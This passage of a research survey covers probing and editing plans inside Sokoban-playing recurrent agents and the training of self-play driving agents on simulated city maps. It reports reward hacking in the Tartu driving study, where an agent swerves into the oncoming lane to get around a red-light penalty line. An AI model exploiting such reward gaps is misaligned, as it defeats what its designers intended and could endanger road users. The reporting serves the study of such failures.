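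*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The original probes for the board position were nonlinear, so they may have computed the position themselves. The type of probe can greatly change the result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small neural network recovered the contents of grid squares from a language model's activity with up to 75.7% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids. The model may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the stronger probe may be computing part of the map itself. Researchers can reduce this doubt by keeping the probe small and comparing it with one that sees only the agent's raw observations.

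A network may also not use the information a probe finds, for instance because that information is left over from an earlier stage of processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but altering those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering the corresponding parts changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

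So researchers also intervene by editing the network's activity. Wijmans and colleagues shortened the blind agents' memory but did not edit the map in it. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, came closer. They studied an agent that sees only a 3 × 3 patch of a 10 × 10 maze, and found the directions of variation in its memory that best matched the shape of its paths. Disturbing these halved the agent's success rate and doubled the length of its paths. The agent evidently needs that activity, but damaging almost anything important would make an agent worse at its task, so the result is weaker evidence of what the activity represents. A more convincing intervention would write a specific false belief or plan into the network and make the agent act on it.

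### Reading plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban, a puzzle set in a small warehouse, has made that kind of intervention possible. The player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the usual version for reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

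*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the type of agent that researchers have studied most closely on the puzzle game Sokoban. It has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, so any ability to plan has to come from model-free training. The network's memory is a stack of grids that line up with the board. Before each move, the network passes information through its layers several times, and each pass is called a tick. DRC agents solve more levels if they get extra ticks before their first move. This is consistent with planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation.

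Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move. The agent already sees where the boxes are, so the researchers probed for two facts about each square's future: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended.

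Each probe read the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and had only 160 adjustable settings, far too few to solve Sokoban. These probes did much better than probes that read the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the probes of the agent's memory, so the network must store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. This is about as much as probing can do to rule out that the probes computed the plan themselves.

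When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and in some levels a longer route replaced an obvious one that turned out to be blocked. In each of 1,000 episodes, the team held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more and more closely. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra ticks.

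### Changing the plan

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues reused the probes. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible value, and adding that list to the 32 numbers at a square pushes the network towards representing the value there:

new activity at a square = old activity + the probe's weights for the chosen value

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the agent's internal representation to mark squares along the short route as "never" and to add a direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size made the agent walk the long way in 27.8% of cases and push the box the long way in 4.1%. The box result is more persuasive because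 the random-edit rate for walking is fairly high. That rate also varied widely from one random edit to another, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough by itself to make the agent walk the long way.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, put similar probes through a harder test, on standard difficult levels instead of handmade ones. Their results separate what a probe can predict from what the agent uses:

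| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended | The same, best of three alternative directions or targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's own steps predicts fairly well, but editing along its direction rarely changes what the agent does. This seems to conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved for walking. Later work on the same kind of network suggests that the agent's planned steps affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. This may explain the difference, because in the handmade levels the agent was walking freely towards the boxes.

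A failed edit also doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square under the box or the agent, while other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan. Large edits have the opposite drawback, because they can make the agent act at random.

Interventions are harder to design than probes, even for current AI systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it formed plans, while withholding the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of 11 separate findings. They did best on the findings that came from probing, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

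### How the network builds its routes

The trained agents also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and that forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the agents did so in place of much of the circling. This behavior makes sense given the reward, because one bad push can lose the agent the 10 points for finishing, far more than the fraction of a point it loses by taking a few extra steps.

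In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how the network builds its plans, without using probes. A DRC layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and many of them directly represent a move. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means a box there will go right. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the best probe. Editing the agent channels did so in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

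The weights between neighbouring squares extend a route. High activity for "push right" at one square raises the same activity at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights extend routes backwards from a target in the same way. At a wall the activity turns negative, and the negative values spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

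The team describes these weights as part of a transition model, and the description fits, because the weights encode where a push takes a box and that a wall blocks it. These are facts about the game's dynamics, not just the present board. This is direct evidence that the agent encodes part of its environment's transition function, even though its training was model-free. Nobody has shown that the network could give the correct outcome of every move in every position. Finding this evidence required access to the network's weights, but a later section covers methods that need only the agent's choices.

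It is less clear whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in that sense. The competing routes found in 2025 narrow the disagreement, because the strength of a route's activity partly functions like a Q-value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and it determines which route wins.

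But the strength of the activity along a route does not reflect the route's length, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and a long route should therefore be worth less than a short one. The agent usually prefers short routes anyway because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The agent's values therefore only partly track what matters for reward, and the speed of the computation substitutes for the step penalty.

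In Sokoban, there is almost no difference between a model of the simulator and a model of reality, because the rules of the puzzle are all there is to know. Researchers can still test whether the agent's knowledge extends beyond the boards it trained on. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. With a new output stage, its core solved a 13 × 17 level, and when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. Its knowledge of how boxes move carried over to the larger boards, but the original weights could not keep the long route on the 40 × 40 level stable.

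## Learning to drive on a digital map of Tartu

A Sokoban simulator contains all the rules of the game, but a simulated city contains only the parts of the road and the traffic code that its designers put there. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want the agents to drive a real car. They checked the agents' driving against individual traffic rules and traced many of the faults to particular gaps in the reward or the simulator.

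The agents learned by self-play: the other drivers in the simulator were copies of the learner. One neural network controlled them all, each from its own position on the road, and learned from their combined experience. A very simple reward can teach basic driving this way. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave agents 1 point for reaching a destination and took away 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward did not cover traffic lights, right of way or pedestrians. After a day of training on one graphics processor, their agents reached 99.8% of their destinations in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, with collisions and road departures together below 0.8%.

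The Tartu team wanted agents that could drive on real streets. They modelled the training on Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Neither group trained its agents on recordings of human drivers.

### A city of lines and boxes

The Tartu map contains 436 km of lanes, from small residential streets to junctions with 16 incoming lanes. Line segments mark the edges of the road and the centre of each lane. Lines also mark where cars must stop, when the rules require it, for traffic lights, stop signs, yield signs and crosswalks. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the designers treated both as yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. The simulator plans routes on a network of lanes in which one lane leads to another only if a car may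 legally make that move.

For each episode, the simulator picks an area 200 metres square and places 32 vehicles in it, ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. A tenth of these start out parked. The simulator also adds as many as 48 stationary vehicles, along with pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere. Each driver receives up to eight waypoints, spaced about five seconds' drive apart along its planned route. In half of the episodes all the traffic lights are off. In the rest, each light changes at random intervals of half a second to 10 seconds. An episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds.

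Ten times a second, the agent receives the position, direction, size and speed of up to 63 nearby objects, and the midpoint, direction and length of up to 200 road segments, with the current colour of any traffic light. It also receives its own size and speed, its place in the lane and its next two waypoints, but no camera images. The data doesn't label objects as cars or pedestrians, because the sensors on the team's real car don't distinguish between them, though size and speed usually indicate which is which. The agent then picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering angles.

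These inputs give the agent the positions of nearby things. It still has to learn how the lines should affect its driving and how the other boxes are about to move.

### Eight reward terms and many kinds of driver

Sisask and colleagues built the reward from eight terms. In the table, C is a weight that the simulator draws at random for each driver and each term, v is speed in metres per second, α is the angle between the car and its lane (0 to 180 degrees), and x is the car's distance in metres from the line the driver prefers to follow.

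| Term | Reward | Range of the random weight or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | Required distance: 1 to 3 m |
| Hitting a vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s², per step | −C | 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in the lane, per step, if α is below 60° | C(0.05/exp(x − 0.5) − x) | Half the time 0.000025 to 0.00025, otherwise 0.00025 to 0.0025; preferred line up to 0.3 m from the centre |
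| Direction, per step | C(min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025(1 − α/90°)) | Half the time 0.000025 to 0.0025, otherwise 0.0025 to 0.025 |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more, per step | 0.00025 × max(cos α, 0) | Fixed |

The random weights produce very different drivers. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is twice the driver's collision weight. A driver with a weight of 1 loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints, but one with a weight of 0.05 loses only 0.1, less than half the reward for one waypoint. A collision ends the run only for drivers with a weight of at least 0.5, so the second driver can keep collecting waypoints. The penalty for driving the wrong way for one second ranges from 0.00025 points at the lowest direction weight to 0.25 at the highest.

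Each driver receives its own weights as inputs, but not those of the others. The network therefore learns a family of policies, and each driver has to deal with others whose priorities it can't observe. The designers hoped this would stop the agents from depending on one style of traffic.

The weights changed how the drivers behaved. Near the end of training, pairs of drivers with collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one such driver was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected by chance. The other driver's caution made little difference, perhaps because one careful driver can do only so much to avoid a crash. Drivers also kept close to the line they preferred. The road-edge weight mattered only below about 0.25. Drivers with higher weights all avoided the edge equally well, since hitting it brings little benefit.

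### Red lights and the oncoming lane

When the designers tested the agent on routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own maps and scoring, they set every weight to its maximum, so the agent should have been about as law-abiding as its training allowed. It still ran many red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations.

In about 16% of cases, the agent found a way to run a red light without being penalised. A traffic light in the Tartu simulator is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the simulator penalises a car for touching the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the agent swerved into that lane to get around it and entered the junction without a penalty. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted.

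With these weights, the direction term does little to discourage the detour. If the simulator measures the car's angle against the oncoming lane, two seconds there incur a penalty of about 0.5 at the highest direction weight, half the maximum penalty for crossing on red. For half of the drivers in training, the penalty for the same two seconds is 0.05 or less. A driver with a high weight on red lines and a very low weight on direction gains most from the detour. Because all drivers share one network, the behaviour may have carried over to the cautious settings used in the tests.

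To do this, the agent has to steer accurately around the end of a line and know that only the line matters, so a poor grasp of the simulator doesn't explain the trick. The agent hasn't learned that the light is meant to keep traffic out of the junction, and nothing in its reward required it to. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, however the car got there.

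In the other 84% of violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. The Tartu simulator allows this because the car isn't touching a red line, but CARLA counts a violation unless the car has driven fully into the junction by the time the light turns red. In most cases, then, the agent followed the rule it had learned, so the raw count of red-light violations is a poor measure of how often it cheats.

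### Stop lines that the agent ignores

The agent also observes stop lines, but the reward has no penalty for them. To test whether they affect its driving, Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which a car on a main road meets another coming out of a side road, at a junction or a roundabout. The side road has a stop line, and the cars would collide if both kept a constant speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the law required the other car to give way every time.

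The team then reran the same situations with the stop lines hidden from the agents. This is a counterfactual test, which checks whether changing only one feature of a situation changes the agent's behaviour. The result differed in only one of the 63 situations, where the car behind the hidden line gave way when it previously hadn't. The test gives no evidence that the agent used the stop lines, even though it could see them in the original runs.

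Even without a penalty, the drivers might have developed a convention of giving way at stop lines. If side-road drivers had tended to do so, the lines would have helped every driver predict the others. But the drivers were all copies of one another, and they settled who went first by some other means, which the experiment doesn't show. In real traffic, where most people follow the convention, an agent that ignores stop lines will misjudge what other drivers expect.

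This also explains most of the stop-sign violations in CARLA. The team reviewed 117 of them. In 62%, no other car was present or none required the agent to give way. In another 24%, the agent stopped for another car, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. On the whole, it had learned to avoid other cars at junctions rather than to obey signs.

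### Turns and pedestrians

The agent learned some lawful behaviour without a specific reward for it. The team set up 128 situations in which the agent had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and in 127 of them it moved to the correct lane before turning. For right turns, it usually changed lanes almost at once. For left turns, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn, later than a careful human driver would.

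No reward term covers turning from the correct lane, but the training routes follow this rule. The simulator plans them along legal connections between lanes, and an agent has to pass within 1 to 3 metres of each waypoint, so it will often miss one if it turns from the wrong lane. The agent may therefore have learned the rule from where its waypoints were placed, with the collision penalty as a further reason to follow it.

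The agent's results with pedestrians were more mixed. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the agent stopped in 39% of 64 situations. When the pedestrian was walking across, it gave way in 85% of cases, stopping before the crosswalk in only 14% and driving over it behind the pedestrian in 71%. In the remaining 15%, it cut across in front. Passing behind is an efficient way to avoid hitting pedestrians who keep walking at a steady pace, as they always do in this simulator, but a real pedestrian might hesitate or turn back.

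The agent's partial success with waiting pedestrians is harder to interpret. It may have learned that a small, still object beside the road sometimes starts to move, which would be useful knowledge about how its environment changes. Hiding the crosswalk lines, as the team did with stop lines, would show whether the agent also associates this movement with crosswalks.

### Hidden differences between cars

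The physics of the simulator needed changes as well. In early experiments, agents took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, because the simulator let them. Sisask and colleagues therefore limited each car's grip. They drew a friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each car and capped its total acceleration at μ × 9.81 m/s². Going round a curve of radius r at speed v takes an acceleration of v²/r, so the fastest possible speed is

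v = √(μ × 9.81 × r)

A car can take a curve with a 20-metre radius at up to 42 km/h at the lowest friction and 57 km/h at the highest. If it enters too fast, it runs wide. The agent isn't told its friction coefficient, so to be safe it has to drive as though its grip were poor.

The designers also multiplied each car's steering by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and its acceleration by another. If the agent's steering command is 10 degrees, the wheels may turn by anything from 9 to 11. In CARLA, where steering and acceleration respond in a more complicated way, agents trained without these two factors steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

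A likely reason is that an agent driving a perfectly predictable car never has to correct itself. It can learn the exact steering angle for each curve, and those angles are wrong in another simulator. When the car's response to steering varies by an amount the agent can't observe, the agent has to keep checking its position in the lane and adjusting. One of the team's two networks receives only current observations, so it can't estimate its car's steering factor from earlier moves and must steer in a way that works across the whole range. The variation seems to have helped by making the policy depend less on an exact model of the car, without giving the agent a better model of CARLA.

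Gigaflow also varied how cars responded to throttle and steering, but it gave each agent the values for its own car. It added random noise to the cars' movement as well, so its agents could not rely on an exact response either.

### Gigaflow's scale and its impatient drivers

Gigaflow simulates 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on eight graphics processors. At the designers' estimate of about $5 per million km, the run costs around $8,000. The roads come from eight synthetic CARLA maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which the designers stretched, flipped and sheared into 128 versions.

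Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomised the reward weights much as the Tartu team later did, and also deliberately made some of the drivers unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The learner trains among these drivers but doesn't learn from their actions, so it gets practice with bad driving without copying it. The variety has limits. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a later self-play system, points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars. *TerraZero* (2026) also notes the uniform dynamics, and that the maps are synthetic.

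A false picture of the world can make an agent behave better. For example, Gigaflow's designers limited red lights to 10 seconds because an agent that discounts future reward is less willing to wait. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything beyond the light by about 3%, and a two-minute wait reduces it by a third. An agent may have up to four goals ahead of it, each worth 1 point, so it could lose as much as 1.3 points by waiting two minutes, which is more than the maximum penalty of 1 for running the light. With a 10-second light it loses at most 0.13 points, so a driver with a high red-light weight has no reason to run the light.

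In the tests, the agents also waited at lights that stayed red much longer. The designers attributed this to the policy being reactive. It has no memory, so it can't distinguish a long wait from a short one. An agent with the same reward and an accurate model of how long real lights stay red would sometimes have good reason to drive through.

The designers also examined Gigaflow's value function directly, with counterfactual tests. They placed a car at every point on a stretch of road and compared the values. The values fell when the car took a sharp corner faster, and when it stood still in front of a moving vehicle. The designers then removed other road users one at a time, and found that some had lowered the value without changing the agent's action. One example was a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light, where the agent could do nothing about the danger. An obstacle 156 metres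 ahead lowered the values along the route and made the agent choose another way. This is good evidence that the agent's values track what matters for its reward, including events some way in the future. It doesn't show that the network could predict the next state of the whole scene.

### Comparing the scores

The Tartu team trained two networks. Deep Sets, which has a memory, reduces each type of observation to a fixed-length list of numbers. The Transformer relates every observed item to every other but uses only current observations.

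| | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable settings | 596,000 | 638,000 | about 6 million |
| Driving experience in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA test routes, driving score out of 100 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
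| Waymax, overall score out of 100 | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

The driving score in CARLA combines how much of the route the agent completes with a penalty for infractions. The Transformer completed 67 to 84% of its routes, depending on the benchmark, and hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points for running red lights and stop signs. A score of 17 against 99 is therefore a misleading measure of how well the agent controls a car in traffic, though it is a fairer measure of lawful driving.

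Sisask and colleagues attribute the stop-sign violations to the missing penalty, but it is unclear whether Gigaflow had such a penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list penalties for running stop signs in their main text, but the formula in their appendix penalises only crossing a stop line at a red light. Gigaflow's agents committed almost no stop-sign violations, which makes more sense if the main text is right. The red-light results are also puzzling because, as far as the Tartu team can tell, Gigaflow modelled lights and penalties in much the same way, yet its agents neither exploited the gap beside the line nor lost many points under CARLA's stricter definition.

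Another possible explanation is the maps. In CARLA, the Tartu agents left their route in 45% of scenarios, often after stopped cars blocked the way to a waypoint. They got stuck in 17%, sometimes in the middle of a tight turn that they had enough room to finish. The team suspects that such turns were unlike anything on the Tartu map. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so its CARLA result is a weaker test of whether its knowledge carries over to new roads.

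Waymax is the fairer comparison, because it uses scenes from recorded traffic in American cities where neither system had trained. Gigaflow still had a fifth as many collisions as the Transformer. The team reviewed 56 of the Transformer's failures and found that 20% were outside its control, because another vehicle appeared in front of the agent's car or inside it. But another 32% came from driving too close to the road edge or swinging the rear of the car into it.

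Scale probably accounts for part of the difference. Gigaflow had 167 times as much driving experience as the Transformer and a network about ten times as large. However, larger networks hardly helped in the Tartu team's preliminary experiments. Gigaflow also discards about 80% of its experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Without this filter, its score on the LAV routes levelled off much lower. Each test involved only one of the two systems, so the tests don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

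### Learning from copies

Gigaflow's agents averaged 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But the designers measured this among 50 copies of the same agent, all set to drive cautiously, with less noise in the physics and regular traffic lights. The result shows that the agents drive very well with each other, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with human drivers on real roads.

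Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested how much this matters. They trained agents in Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive*, the open simulator that the Tartu team had adapted, and then replaced the surrounding traffic. Among copies of themselves, the agents caused almost no collisions. Among cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, they caused at least ten times as many, and training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement. In 1,000 busy scenes, an agent with a simple reward scored 59 out of 100 among copies, 45 among the rule-following cars and 37 among replayed human drivers. (The replayed drivers can't react to the agent, which makes the last test harder than real traffic in one respect.)

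These agents had learned how traffic behaves when everyone drives as they do. Other drivers are part of the environment's transition function, and in self-play they share the agent's habits. Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's randomised rewards as an effective remedy, though one that takes a lot of computation. The Tartu agents also had randomised rewards but still relied on others to cooperate. In CARLA they sometimes met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both cars braked and then stood still because neither would try to resolve the situation. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened when it failed to give way at a four-way stop.

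Sisask and colleagues consider their agents' collision rates too high for real streets, and the training assumed that a car detects everything around it perfectly. They plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors. Some of the missing rules would be easy to add to the reward, such as a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, but the team has not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a stop line. For rules that are hard to program, they suggest learning partly from human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does this with as little as 30 minutes of recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead adapts an existing driving agent to a new city through self-play on that city's map.

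## Building a simulated city from a lane map or a video model

The Tartu agents trained on a map of the city where their designers want them to drive. A company that plans to operate in many cities needs a training environment for each one, and recording enough human driving is slow and expensive. A lane map is much easier to get, and copies of the agent can act as the traffic. Engineers can also train a video model that generates the city frame by frame. The video model fills in everything that happens in a street, most of which a map leaves out, but some of the details it generates are unchecked.

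### Moving a driver from Boston to Singapore

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* relies on the map. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in Boston and adapts it to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy never trains on recordings of people driving in Singapore.

The designers took 3,200 segments of the Singapore map. A program places cars at random along the lanes of each segment, matching the city's estimated traffic density. Moving cars start at about 85% of the speed limit on average. Each gets a goal farther along the lanes, roughly as far as it would travel in nine seconds. The program generates eight random scenes per segment, for a total of 25,600. One neural network drives all the cars and trains for a billion steps.

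The reward has the same three terms that Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used: 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. No term covers lanes, speed or driving on the left. The policy can still learn which side to use, because the program puts cars and goals on lanes that run in the legal direction.

Many styles of driving would earn this reward equally well, so the designers added a penalty for moving away from the Boston policy. At each step they compare the two policies' probabilities:

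D = the sum over all actions a of p₀(a) × ln(p₀(a) / p(a))

Here p₀(a) is the probability that the Boston policy takes action a, and p(a) is the adapted policy's probability of taking it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical. Training maximises the usual reinforcement learning objective minus 0.08 times the average of D.

Suppose the Boston policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the adapted policy passes on the left 90% of the time, D is 0.51. At 99.9% it is 2.76, and it grows without limit as the probability of passing on the right approaches zero. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from abandoning something that Boston drivers often do, though it can still do so where the reward is large enough.

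The designers tested the result on 800 recorded Singapore scenes that they had kept out of training:

| Policy | Goals reached | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3 to 94.3% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore from scratch, no human data | about 99% | about 0.65 to 0.70 |
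| Replayed human drives, rounded to the policy's actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's row gives ranges because the designers saved many versions during training, and those that reach the most goals are slightly less realistic. The realism score compares the policy's drives with what people did in the same scenes. It covers nine features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and time to a possible collision, and gives double weight to collisions and road departures. Even the replayed human drives miss some goals, because rounding each movement to one of the policy's actions moves the car off course. Without the rounding, they reach every goal and score 0.858.

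Most of NOMAD's gain came from staying on the road. Failed runs in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% of all runs to 0.9%, and failed runs with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. These figures don't include collisions in successful runs, which are possible because a collision doesn't stop the car in this simulator. A run counts as a success if the car comes within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds, even if it hit another car on the way.

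### Does the agent need Singapore's own map?

The improvement might have come simply from more practice. To check this, the designers ran imitation and self-play entirely in Boston and then tested the policy in Singapore. It did better than the original policy, but its success levelled off far below NOMAD's and its realism hardly improved. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the Boston version practised on recorded scenes and NOMAD on generated ones.)

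The switch from driving on the right to driving on the left doesn't explain much either. When the designers mirrored the Singapore map so that its traffic kept to the right, the unadapted Boston policy reached 44.0% of its goals instead of 42.3%. NOMAD also brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side. The shape of the roads seems to matter more. In one example, the Boston policy drifts off a Singapore road because the lanes are narrower than those it trained on.

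The traffic in the generated scenes was not very realistic. In a typical generated scene, the cars were 124 metres from their nearest neighbours, compared with 27 metres in the recorded test scenes, and almost all of them were moving, compared with half. A simple classifier given only such statistics could tell generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. Training on the generated scenes still helped. Moderate errors in the density estimate made almost no difference, though large ones lowered the success rate. One reason may be that the test requires little negotiation with other drivers, since the median test scene contains three vehicles.

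The policy evidently learned a lot about Singapore's roads, but the results don't show how general that knowledge is. All the Singapore recordings come from one district, so the training and test scenes share the same streets. The policy doesn't receive its coordinates, which makes it harder to memorise places, but a test in another district would be more informative. A version that also trained on 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers did only modestly better than NOMAD, so on this test the map provided most of what the policy could have learned from the recordings.

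NOMAD still relied on some recorded traffic. The map data had no speed limits, so the designers used the highest starting speed among the recorded cars in each segment. They also fitted the traffic density to recorded scenes. Posted limits and roadside sensors could supply the same information elsewhere.

The simulator also leaves out the mechanics of driving. Every tenth of a second, the policy shifts the car by up to 2 metres forwards, backwards or sideways and turns it by up to 45 degrees, and the simulator carries out the move exactly, which no real car can do. The agents in Tartu, by contrast, had to cope with limited grip and imprecise steering. During NOMAD's training, the part of the realism score that covers speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, while the part that covers position on the road rose from about 0.55 to 0.87.

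### What a lane map can't supply

Some omissions are physical. The Singapore map doesn't mark kerbside parking, so the program couldn't put parked cars where people actually park. In tests with many parked cars, the policy sometimes drove too cautiously to reach its goal in time. Cars that started in an unmapped car park drove erratically.

Drivers' customs are harder to add. The policy trained from scratch in Singapore reached 99% of its goals, more than NOMAD, but drove much less like a person. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that an agent whose only aim is to arrive safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. In the paper's experiments, agents trained purely by self-play behaved less strangely, but they drove very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other cars. Discounting encourages agents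 to hurry, and these finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for agents that had also learned from people.

To correct this, the team trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving, about 0.04% of the training data in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They froze this policy and used it as an anchor, with the same kind of penalty as in NOMAD. The agent learned from scratch through 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The whole process took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

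The team then put each agent among cars that replayed recorded human drives, in 10,000 scenes from outside the training data. SMART, in the last row, is a leading imitation method:

| Human driving used | Collisions the agent caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
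| 52 days, imitation only (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With thirty minutes of human driving data, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The remaining collisions were milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the 200 hardest scenes, agents with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases.

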